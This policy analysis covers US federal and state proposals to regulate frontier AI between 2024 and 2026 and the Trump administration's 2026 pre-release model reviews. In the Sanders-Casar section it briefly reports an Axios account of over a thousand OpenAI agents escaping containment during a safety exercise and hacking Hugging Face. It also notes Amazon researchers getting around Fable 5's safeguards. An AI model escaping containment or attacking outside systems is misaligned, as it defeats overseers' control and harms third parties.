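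## Bills and laws that reused the order's threshold, 2024 to 2026

Between April 2024 and September 2026, members of Congress made five notable proposals to regulate the most powerful AI models. Four use the threshold from Biden's order, 10^26 operations, and one names the order as its source. None had become law by early December 2026. States did pass laws, which require companies to disclose information but not to get permission.

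| Proposal | Models covered | Government's power over a model | Link to the order | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework, April 2024 | Above 10^26 operations | License needed for release | Cites the order for the threshold | Became a milder bill |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Above 10^26 operations | Commerce may prohibit release after a review | Copies two thresholds, doesn't name the order | Expired in January 2025 |
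| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Above 10^26 operations | No release without joining federal tests, but no pass mark | Same threshold, doesn't name the order | No action after referral to committee, as of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Commerce may suspend a model in an emergency | Same threshold, doesn't name the order | Introduced in the House |
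| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence, defined by abilities | Ban, plus a pause on advanced AI until a regulator is ready | None apparent | Introduced |

### From a license to a veto

On April 16, 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King sent a plan to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Reed's office called it the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from future models.

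AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces the senators' plan. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI would report big purchases and vet their customers. Developers would notify an oversight body before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and would have to build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. They would then need a license to release the model, which might allow open-source release if the model was low-risk but only release to vetted customers if it was riskier. The senators left open whether the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or an interagency committee would issue the licenses.

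The senators' plan would require a license to release a model but only a notice to train one. It comes closer than any other congressional proposal to what critics of the order had predicted, because it keeps most of the order's reporting scheme and adds the power to refuse a license. The senators called 10^26 operations "the standard identified by Executive Order 14110" and suggested taking the hardware threshold from the order too.

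Brad Smith's blueprint of May 2023, which predated the order, had already combined notices of training runs and customer checks with a license for deployment. The order gave the senators a threshold and perhaps a familiar outline, but they cited nothing that officials had learned from developers' reports, which BIS had started to request less than three months earlier.

The four senators introduced a bill that December, with Democrat Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor. Angus King's Senate office (2024) presented it as a product of the group's earlier work, but the bill no longer included a license. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would create a safety review office in the Commerce Department. Before releasing a model, a developer would test it with an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results. Officials would then have up to 90 days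 to review the model and could prohibit its release if the safeguards were inadequate. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

Unlike a licensing law, the bill would let a company release its model if officials did nothing. Hassan's office advertised this as a "presumption of approval" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The bill doesn't explicitly require a developer to wait out the 90 days, but it lets Commerce set timelines by regulation. If the wait were compulsory, the scheme would come close to preclearance, since officials could stop any covered model before its public release.

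The bill's definition of a large datacenter almost certainly came from the order, because it combines 10^20 operations per second with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, the same pair of numbers as section 4.2(b). The figure of 10^26 alone could have come from the July 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The bill would also have required chip sellers, as well as cloud companies, to run customer checks on foreign buyers.

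The sponsors justified the bill in its findings by citing testimony at a Senate hearing in September 2023, a month before Biden signed the order, that the government might lack the legal authority to respond to extreme AI risks. The findings do not mention the order or the reports.

The bill would have given Commerce less control over the threshold than the order did, because the department could only recommend changes to Congress. But the bill counted anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as a developer. So a startup that fine-tuned someone else's very large open-weight model could have had to test it and notify Commerce before releasing its version, however little computing the startup had used itself. The sponsors introduced the bill two weeks before that Congress ended, and AGORA lists it as defunct.

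### Two plans from outside Congress

The most explicit plan for moving from light oversight to licensing appeared in *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report dated February 26, 2024. Gladstone AI, a small company that advises on AI risk, produced it as a contractor for the State Department. *Defense in Depth* states on its first page that its views are not those of the department or the government.

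Claims Journal (2024) summarizes the proposed sequence. Interim safeguards would come first, then basic regulatory oversight that would also "strengthen U.S. government capacity for later stages", then a full legal regime under a new regulatory agency, and eventually international rules. Early oversight was meant to prepare officials for stricter control, much as Bullock later argued that the BIS rule would. At least some people advising the government therefore saw oversight and licensing as successive steps, though this doesn't show that officials adopted the plan.

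The report also discussed compute thresholds for licensing. In a reply to the essay *On the Gladstone Report*, one of the report's writers said that all the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". Because the field was changing quickly, the report instead proposed giving the regulator broad freedom to set the rules. A critic worried about expanding powers would find that freedom more alarming than any particular number.

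The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote a model bill meant to correspond to the last domestic stage of Gladstone's plan. It published the bill on March 11 as the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) and released a version for congressional offices in April as *Model Legislation* (2024). The bill called for permits for advanced AI, monitoring of hardware, a dedicated government office, changes to liability law and emergency powers. The announcement, which Zvi (2024) reproduced in *RTFB*, described the model legislation as "sweeping".

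Neil Chilson, who had also attacked the legal basis of Biden's reporting duty, criticized the emergency powers. The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, replied in a *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that Chilson had exaggerated how long the powers could last, because they would lapse after two months, not six, unless the president approved them. In April 2025 the group published a new model bill, which it described in *Model Legislation* as establishing testing requirements.

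### Testing now, licensing perhaps later

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had asked for a licensing regime seven weeks before the order, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. The bill would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. A company that did not comply could not lawfully release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

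The bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release, although its ban on release makes it sound like preclearance. A company that has joined the program and supplied everything officials want may release a model even if the tests go badly. The bill doesn't explain when a company has done enough, so officials might gain some leverage by asking for more material at an awkward moment. They would still have no express power to reject a model because it was dangerous.

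The bill would require the energy secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and to update it every year. The plan would include recommended "licensing requirements", which only Congress could turn into law. The program would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including possible nationalization, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The energy secretary could propose a different threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

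A blogger who follows security legislation repeated the 2023 prediction almost exactly. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) acknowledged that the bill would not let the department regulate developers, but called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to "morph into an active regulatory effort". The prediction has more support here than it had in 2023 because this bill expressly orders officials to study the next step, which Biden's order did not do for the developers' reports.

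Still, the senators had already called for mandatory licenses before the order, in a 2023 framework that had no compute threshold. Their 2025 bill adds the threshold but postpones licensing. If the order influenced them, it was probably in how they decided which models to cover. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no action on the bill after it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day.

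### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main frontier AI bill before Congress in late 2026. They drew it from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill uses the word "license" many times, but the licenses are for the organizations that evaluate AI companies, and no model needs one.

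Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model, including the results of its risk assessments, no later than the day of release. It would also have 72 hours to tell Commerce about a critical safety incident, such as theft of the weights. Heavier duties depend on money as well as compute:

- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and send Commerce regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.
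- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a licensed evaluator, which would report on its safety measures at least twice a year.

Companies in both groups would have to register and could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement would cover only owners, addresses and contacts, and officials could not reject it, so a company that filed the form and paid the fee could proceed. The requirement would therefore not work as a license to train, although the clause reads like one on its own. The fine for not filing would be $10,000 a day.

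Commerce also could not block developers indirectly by refusing to license any evaluators, because the duty to hire one begins a year after the department first licenses an evaluator with capacity to take clients. Evaluators can recommend changes, but they can't veto a release. To turn the evaluation requirement into preclearance, a later Congress would have to pass a short but conspicuous amendment making a favorable assessment a condition of release.

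Unlike Biden's order, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must be one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Take again the company whose model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen. Under the FRONTIER Act, as under the order, the company could release the model without asking. But if its licensed evaluator thought the danger imminent, the evaluator would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could halt the model with a provisional order, in urgent cases without warning. That order lasts up to 45 days. A final order issued before it lapses adds 90 more:

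45 + 90 = 135 days

The secretary would need to make a new finding every 90 days to keep the model suspended for longer. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges until there is a final order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones could bring ten years in prison. A 135-day suspension could be as damaging as a refused license for a company that leads its rivals by only a few months.

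The bill would still create a prohibition rather than a licensing requirement, because developers could act freely until the secretary intervened. It does combine reporting with a power to stop developers, the connection critics feared. But Congress would have to vote to create the new reports and the power together, and the bill does not use the information BIS collected in 2024.

Obernolte and Trahan's bill also includes limits on government power that the order lacked. Commerce may raise the compute threshold but not lower it. No other official, "including the President", could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own procedure. That would rule out most of the inventive uses of the Defense Production Act that lawyers discussed in 2024, though a president could still claim a different ground. The bill would also stop states from requiring approval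 to train or release a model if the requirement's purpose is to reduce catastrophic risks. Someone who feared licensing but accepted reporting might well prefer this bill to no federal law.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic circulated a weaker alternative, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk, with the same floor of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court first, and no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with Commerce instead of obtaining a license.

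The angriest reactions came from people who wanted more control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft arguably made it legally harder than it already was to prevent a dangerous release. Stanciuc reported that Charlie Bullock, who had welcomed the BIS reporting rule, said that unless auditors were licensed, they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

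Anthropic promised to rewrite its draft bill's wording on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the head of the company's federal affairs team as saying that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. OpenAI's chief executive had asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, but by then the company had moved toward the state model. In June 2026 it proposed writing the states' AI safety laws into federal law and then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

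### A ban until the rules are ready

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would forbid developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and "model review processes". MeriTalk reported that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency.

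A ban is stricter than a license because no company can get approval. The pause is more relevant to the prediction, because companies would resume work under government review, which would be preclearance if the regulator could reject a model.

The summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so this proposal draws little on the order's way of measuring models. Its motive is also recent. Sanders's office announced the bill on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, complaining of frightening new stories almost every day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), which described the bill's level of support as unclear, reported that the announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.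 Such an incident could have prompted calls for a ban even if developers had never reported to Commerce.

### State laws without licenses

California was the first state to try the threshold, in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models above 10^26 operations. At the time, nobody was thought to have trained a model that large. The bill did not require a state license, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law with the same threshold. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but the state can't refuse to let them train or release a model. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold for similar duties.

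CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, and lists bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts along with the two laws. Some of the industry supported this approach, including Anthropic (2025), which endorsed SB 53 and said it had done so after considering the lessons of SB 1047, though it would have preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state laws.

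These bills and laws are the best evidence of what legislators do with a compute threshold once they have one to copy. Legislators kept using the figure after the order ended, but both state laws applied it to disclosure requirements, and of the four federal proposals that used it, only the April 2024 framework required a license. The threshold defines which models a law covers, but legislators still have to decide what to require.

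The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, probably took its definitions, including the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, from California's disclosure law and not directly from Biden's order. The bill and the California law use the same casualty and damage figures and count later fine-tuning toward the threshold in the same way.

### How many models are above 10^26?

A fixed threshold covers more models each year even if nobody amends it. The leading models of 2023 and early 2024 were well below the order's threshold. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* places GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at around 10^25 operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 3 was probably the first known model to cross the threshold. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order.

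In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. These are forecasts, and even a count of existing models depends on estimates, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. The growth rate that Henshall reported in 2023, a doubling every six months, gives a rough idea of how far the frontier may have moved. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to December 2026 is 45 months, or 7.5 doublings:

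2.1 × 10^25 × 2^7.5 ≈ 3.8 × 10^27 operations

At that rate, the largest models would now be at about 38 times the threshold, which no model had reached when Biden signed the order.

Ng was therefore right that a fixed number would cover more and more models. Whether it also covers small companies depends on the law's other requirements. Under the FRONTIER Act, a startup that could train such a model for $4 million in the 2030s would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. It would not need an audit, registration or a safety framework until its AI spending reached $1 billion over three years. The Commerce Department could also raise the threshold, and would have to consider doing so at least every two years.

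### The Congress of January 2027

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats, who won both houses in November 2026, will then decide which bills come to a vote. The FRONTIER Act is an obvious candidate because it already has a sponsor from each party. Judging by the quarrel over Anthropic's draft, lawmakers will probably disagree about whether evaluators need licenses, whether Commerce or a judge should decide to block a model, and how much state law to override.

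A license for models could return if Congress passed a revived Hawley-Blumenthal bill and then acted on the energy secretary's recommendations, or if it adopted the model reviews in the Sanders-Casar plan. Reason magazine reported in November that Casar has also called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI and described it as a priority for the next Congress. Any of these measures would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

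## Pre-release review under Trump in 2026 and the renewed licensing prediction

While these bills waited in Congress, the administration that had revoked Biden's order began reviewing AI models. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Within four weeks, officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back another. Critics again predicted licensing, and several soon said it was already in place.

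### From Claude Mythos Preview to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complex software flaws and work out how to exploit them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company said it had found thousands of vulnerabilities, and such a model greatly shortens the time hackers need to launch an attack. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' analyses, says the arrival of new frontier models prompted a marked change in an administration that had consistently resisted anything it thought might slow AI.

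Google, Microsoft and other companies agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The same month, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared the release of an AI model to drug approval, the standard example of preclearance.

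Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected the draft a few hours before. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. The draft had asked developers to make models available up to 90 days before release. The order he signed twelve days later cut this to 30 days.

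### What the order asks of developers

Most of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is about defending computer systems against hackers. Section 3, which deals with new AI models, gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to create a secret test and a voluntary procedure for using it.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations. A model that crosses a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order contains no other definition, so a developer can't tell from the text whether its model is covered.

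Under the voluntary procedure, a developer could ask whether a model in development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. If a developer hands over a model on September 1 and the government uses its full 30 days, the partners get it on October 1. If they then try it out for three weeks, the public gets it on October 22, 51 days after the government did.

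The order doesn't limit the partners' stage. It also sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered, or for officials to agree on the partners. Neil Chilson, who had attacked the legal basis of Biden's reporting duty, approved of the shorter preview but warned that officials could use these gaps to favor some companies over others. A developer can still legally ignore the whole procedure, because the order contains no penalty for staying out.

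| Feature | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Compulsory, once Commerce required the reports | Voluntary |
| What the government gets | Information on training, weights, safety tests and computing clusters | Use of the model itself |
| Which models | Interim threshold of 10^26 operations | Models above a secret threshold of cyber ability |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and others | Cyberattacks |
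| Timing | Ongoing, with no link to release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Lead agency | Commerce | NSA, Treasury and Homeland Security |
| Statute cited for the developers' part | Defense Production Act | None |
| Power to refuse release | None | None |
| Clause disclaiming licensing | None | Section 3(c) |

Trump's order demands less of developers than Biden's 2023 order, but officials would learn more about the models of those who cooperate. With access to a model, they can run their own tests instead of reading the company's account of its tests, as they would have under Biden's order. This review is also closer to what a licensing office would do, since it takes place before release and concerns what the model can do.

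### What section 3(c) rules out

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Sacks accepted the order after the preview period was cut to 30 days, and said it expressly forbade a licensing regime.

Section 3(c) stops officials from citing section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but it doesn't take away any power they have under other laws. Section 5 expressly preserves those powers. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that faced an unofficial license requirement could not sue over a breach of section 3(c). The company would have to argue that officials had no statutory authority for the requirement.

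That argument would be strong against a formal licensing scheme. Just Security, a law and policy publication, expects the courts to block any such scheme that lacks a plausible basis in statute. If so, Trump would have lacked the power to impose one even without the disclaimer.

### First reactions

Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, warned after the signing that the order was preparing the infrastructure for licensing. He also objected to the secret threshold because most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training was covered. Ball suspected that officials wanted to hide their failure to agree on anything better than 10^26 operations. Outsiders can't check whether the threshold is based on compute alone, which would be an odd way to carry out an order that calls for tests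 of cyber ability.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2023 had hoped that Biden's reporting duty would lead to stricter rules, considered the new scheme mandatory in practice. He expected every leading developer to take part, because a company that refused the president could expect to suffer for it. He still preferred the order to no policy, and wanted Congress to replace it with a proper law.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* accepted section 3(c) as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", but argued that the same section "builds the scaffolding" for a workable mandatory regime by creating a government test of when a model becomes dangerous. It called this a stronger foundation than Biden's order. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) likewise told clients that the framework could become a basis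 for "more substantial federal oversight".

The benchmark is a good reason to take this view seriously. Biden's order relied on compute because no such test existed, and a good measure of cyber ability would partly solve that problem for a future licensing office. But a secret threshold would work badly in a licensing law, because companies would need to know when they had to apply and what they had to show.

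Others were less worried. Samuel Hammond, who in 2023 had expected officials to use the Defense Production Act against dangerous models, thought review was less likely to turn into licensing than Ball did. He mainly wanted a civilian agency to run it. Andrew Ng, the best-known critic of licensing in 2023, thought the order was a reasonable compromise. The order omits two things he had complained about in 2023, reporting requirements and the use of compute to measure danger.

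### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with strong safeguards for general use, a week after Trump signed the order. Researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a way around some of the safeguards, and officials feared that hackers could do the same. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, wherever they lived.

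Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the reported method exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company said the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that, in an open letter, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's point about the capability. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to work with them.

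The June directive stretched Commerce's export powers considerably. It restricted most foreign employees and online access to closed models, which even Biden's diffusion rule had not done.

It also exposed a weakness in the distinction between export licensing and domestic licensing. Anthropic could still legally sell its models in the United States, but only if it checked every user's nationality. Because it had no system for doing that, the export control had the effect of a nationwide recall for 19 days.

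Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to Steptoe, Commerce's AI laboratory had tested the model's new safety filter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organizations.

The critics of 2023 had predicted that control would follow reporting. Here Commerce imposed the control first, then lifted it partly in return for the company's promise to report.

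### The delay of GPT-5.6

Officials also intervened with OpenAI, but only through a request. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

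OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it instead launched a preview for about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer, which OpenAI had not expected. There was no public list of partners and no way to apply. OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

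On July 7 the administration gave OpenAI what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called "the green light", and the public got the model two days later. The request therefore delayed the general release by 13 days. It may also have affected the product, because Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI made many changes during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Officials had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, and it did not exist yet, so the Substack essay *Fables* called the staggered launch a "sneak preview" of the regime to come. But approving individual customers went beyond the order's text, which describes the government and developer choosing trusted partners together.

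### A framework that nobody can read

The administration said on August 3 that it had finished the framework, and it planned to discuss the text with industry the next day. An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the text or when companies would start using it.

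Small developers had special reason to object. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview of the framework. A coalition from the left and the right was asking for the framework to be published. Many critics had said Biden's order favored large companies, but its thresholds were public. Under the 2026 framework, a large company that has seen the rules can plan a launch around them, while a startup may not know they apply to it.

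The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected on October 9 that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centers check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Four days later the framework was still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what the public didn't know, including which models the framework covered and whether developers could share those models with other governments.

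For the same reason, the public has no reliable list of participants. By the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic were working with officials on "a repeatable process for future model releases," according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Google and Microsoft had made their own access agreements before the order. None of this proves that a particular company has joined the August framework.

Trump also announced an AI task force on October 4, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Like the NSA's role in the June order, the task force put intelligence officials in charge of work that Biden had largely given to Commerce. It did not by itself require anyone to submit a model, and Congress had not made review mandatory by early December.

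### Has licensing arrived?

Ball had earlier said the order might lead to licensing, but by the end of June he argued that it already had. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that the order had really created an involuntary preapproval regime and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. He added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get licensed.

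Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already argued that the Fable shutdown "effectively established a licensing regime", since the government had shown that it could and would force a model off the market. It noted the irony that AI safety advocates, including Anthropic, had long wanted something similar. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considered the interventions together. It conceded that no single step amounted to licensing, but argued that officials now decided what standards a model must meet, who could get early access and when it could be released to the public.

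These measures have not legally created a licensing regime for ordinary releases. OpenAI would have broken no known rule by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, and the Fable directive formally concerned foreign nationals. A power to take a product off the market also differs from a license requirement because it is a prohibition.

The practical case is stronger. OpenAI waited for approval that officials could have withheld, two weeks after its main rival lost its best model for failing to satisfy those officials. A company in that position has good reason to treat a request as an order. The arrangement for Mythos 5 comes closest to a real license, because only approved American organizations could use the model and Commerce could presumably restore the export controls if Anthropic served anyone else.

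But two disputes within a month are a small sample, and both concerned models with unusual hacking skills. Zvi's view would be better tested if a company released a comparable model without showing it to officials first. If nothing happened to that company, the scheme would look voluntary. Fable 5 is not quite such a case, because Anthropic said it had worked with the government to test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic therefore lost access to its market despite cooperating.

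The new system is worse for companies than licensing in one respect. A license normally specifies what its holder may do and protects the holder as long as it keeps to the conditions. Ball noted that even the FDA must give its reasons in writing and let a company appeal. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had similar protections.

Such discretion gives officials leverage. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, warned that an administration able to hold up an AI company's revenue could extract concessions, which might begin with safety and eventually include control over what a model may say. The Center for American Progress worried that a president could give his own party's national committee early access and deny it to the other party's. Neither reported that this had happened, and the known terms of the Anthropic agreement concern security and access, but secrecy would make abuse hard to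 detect.

Several critics wanted the government's powers clarified rather than weakened. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress, which in 2024 had urged the White House to consider using existing emergency powers on AI, now wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions with judicial review. The Atlantic Council proposed public criteria, a written finding sent to Congress within 48 hours, and a 30-day limit on emergency orders unless officials produced new evidence. The time limit alone would not have helped Anthropic, whose models were at least partly available again after 19 days.

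### The 2023 order or new capabilities?

New capabilities explain most of what happened in 2026. The June order came two months after the Mythos preview and covers only the kind of ability that made Mythos alarming. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, a post on Zvi's blog, quotes an Axios source who said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, not because it had suddenly decided to take a heavier hand. Officials would very probably have worried about a model that could find thousands of software flaws even if Biden had never asked companies for reports.

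The information behind the Fable directive came from Amazon's researchers, not from a government register. The directive's legal force came from export controls, which long predate Biden's order. The June order doesn't mention the 10^26 threshold, cites none of the powers Biden had used to collect reports, and gives most of the work to different agencies. Little in the order suggests that reporting led to licensing in the ways critics described in 2023.

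Thierer's prediction that voluntary guidance would become regulation fits best, since the treatment of GPT-5.6 looks much like that. But he was thinking of agencies building on NIST's guidance under Biden's order. In 2026 the White House pressed for compliance before the voluntary framework was finished, though it had promised to remove such burdens.

Commerce's AI laboratory, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is one real link between Biden's order and the 2026 review. The department founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, to help carry out its duties under the order, and the Trump administration kept it under a new name. Commerce therefore had experienced staff when it needed to test Fable's new filter. This partly supports Charlie Bullock's point about expertise, but the staff gained their experience mostly by testing models under voluntary agreements, so the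 laboratory's usefulness in 2026 is weak evidence about the effect of the compulsory reports.

The 2023 debate probably influenced section 3(c) as well. Sacks said he had pushed for the language against licensing, and a president has little reason to disclaim a power unless people fear he will claim it. That fear was widespread enough to get a disclaimer into the order, but the disclaimer did not stop the Commerce Department from using another law ten days later.

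The main problem was that officials had no public criteria for deciding when a model was too dangerous and no settled procedure for acting on that judgment. Biden's 2023 order had not supplied either. The reports it required, had they continued, might have helped officials a little in preparing a milder response, by telling them about planned models earlier. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both shown officials their models before release.
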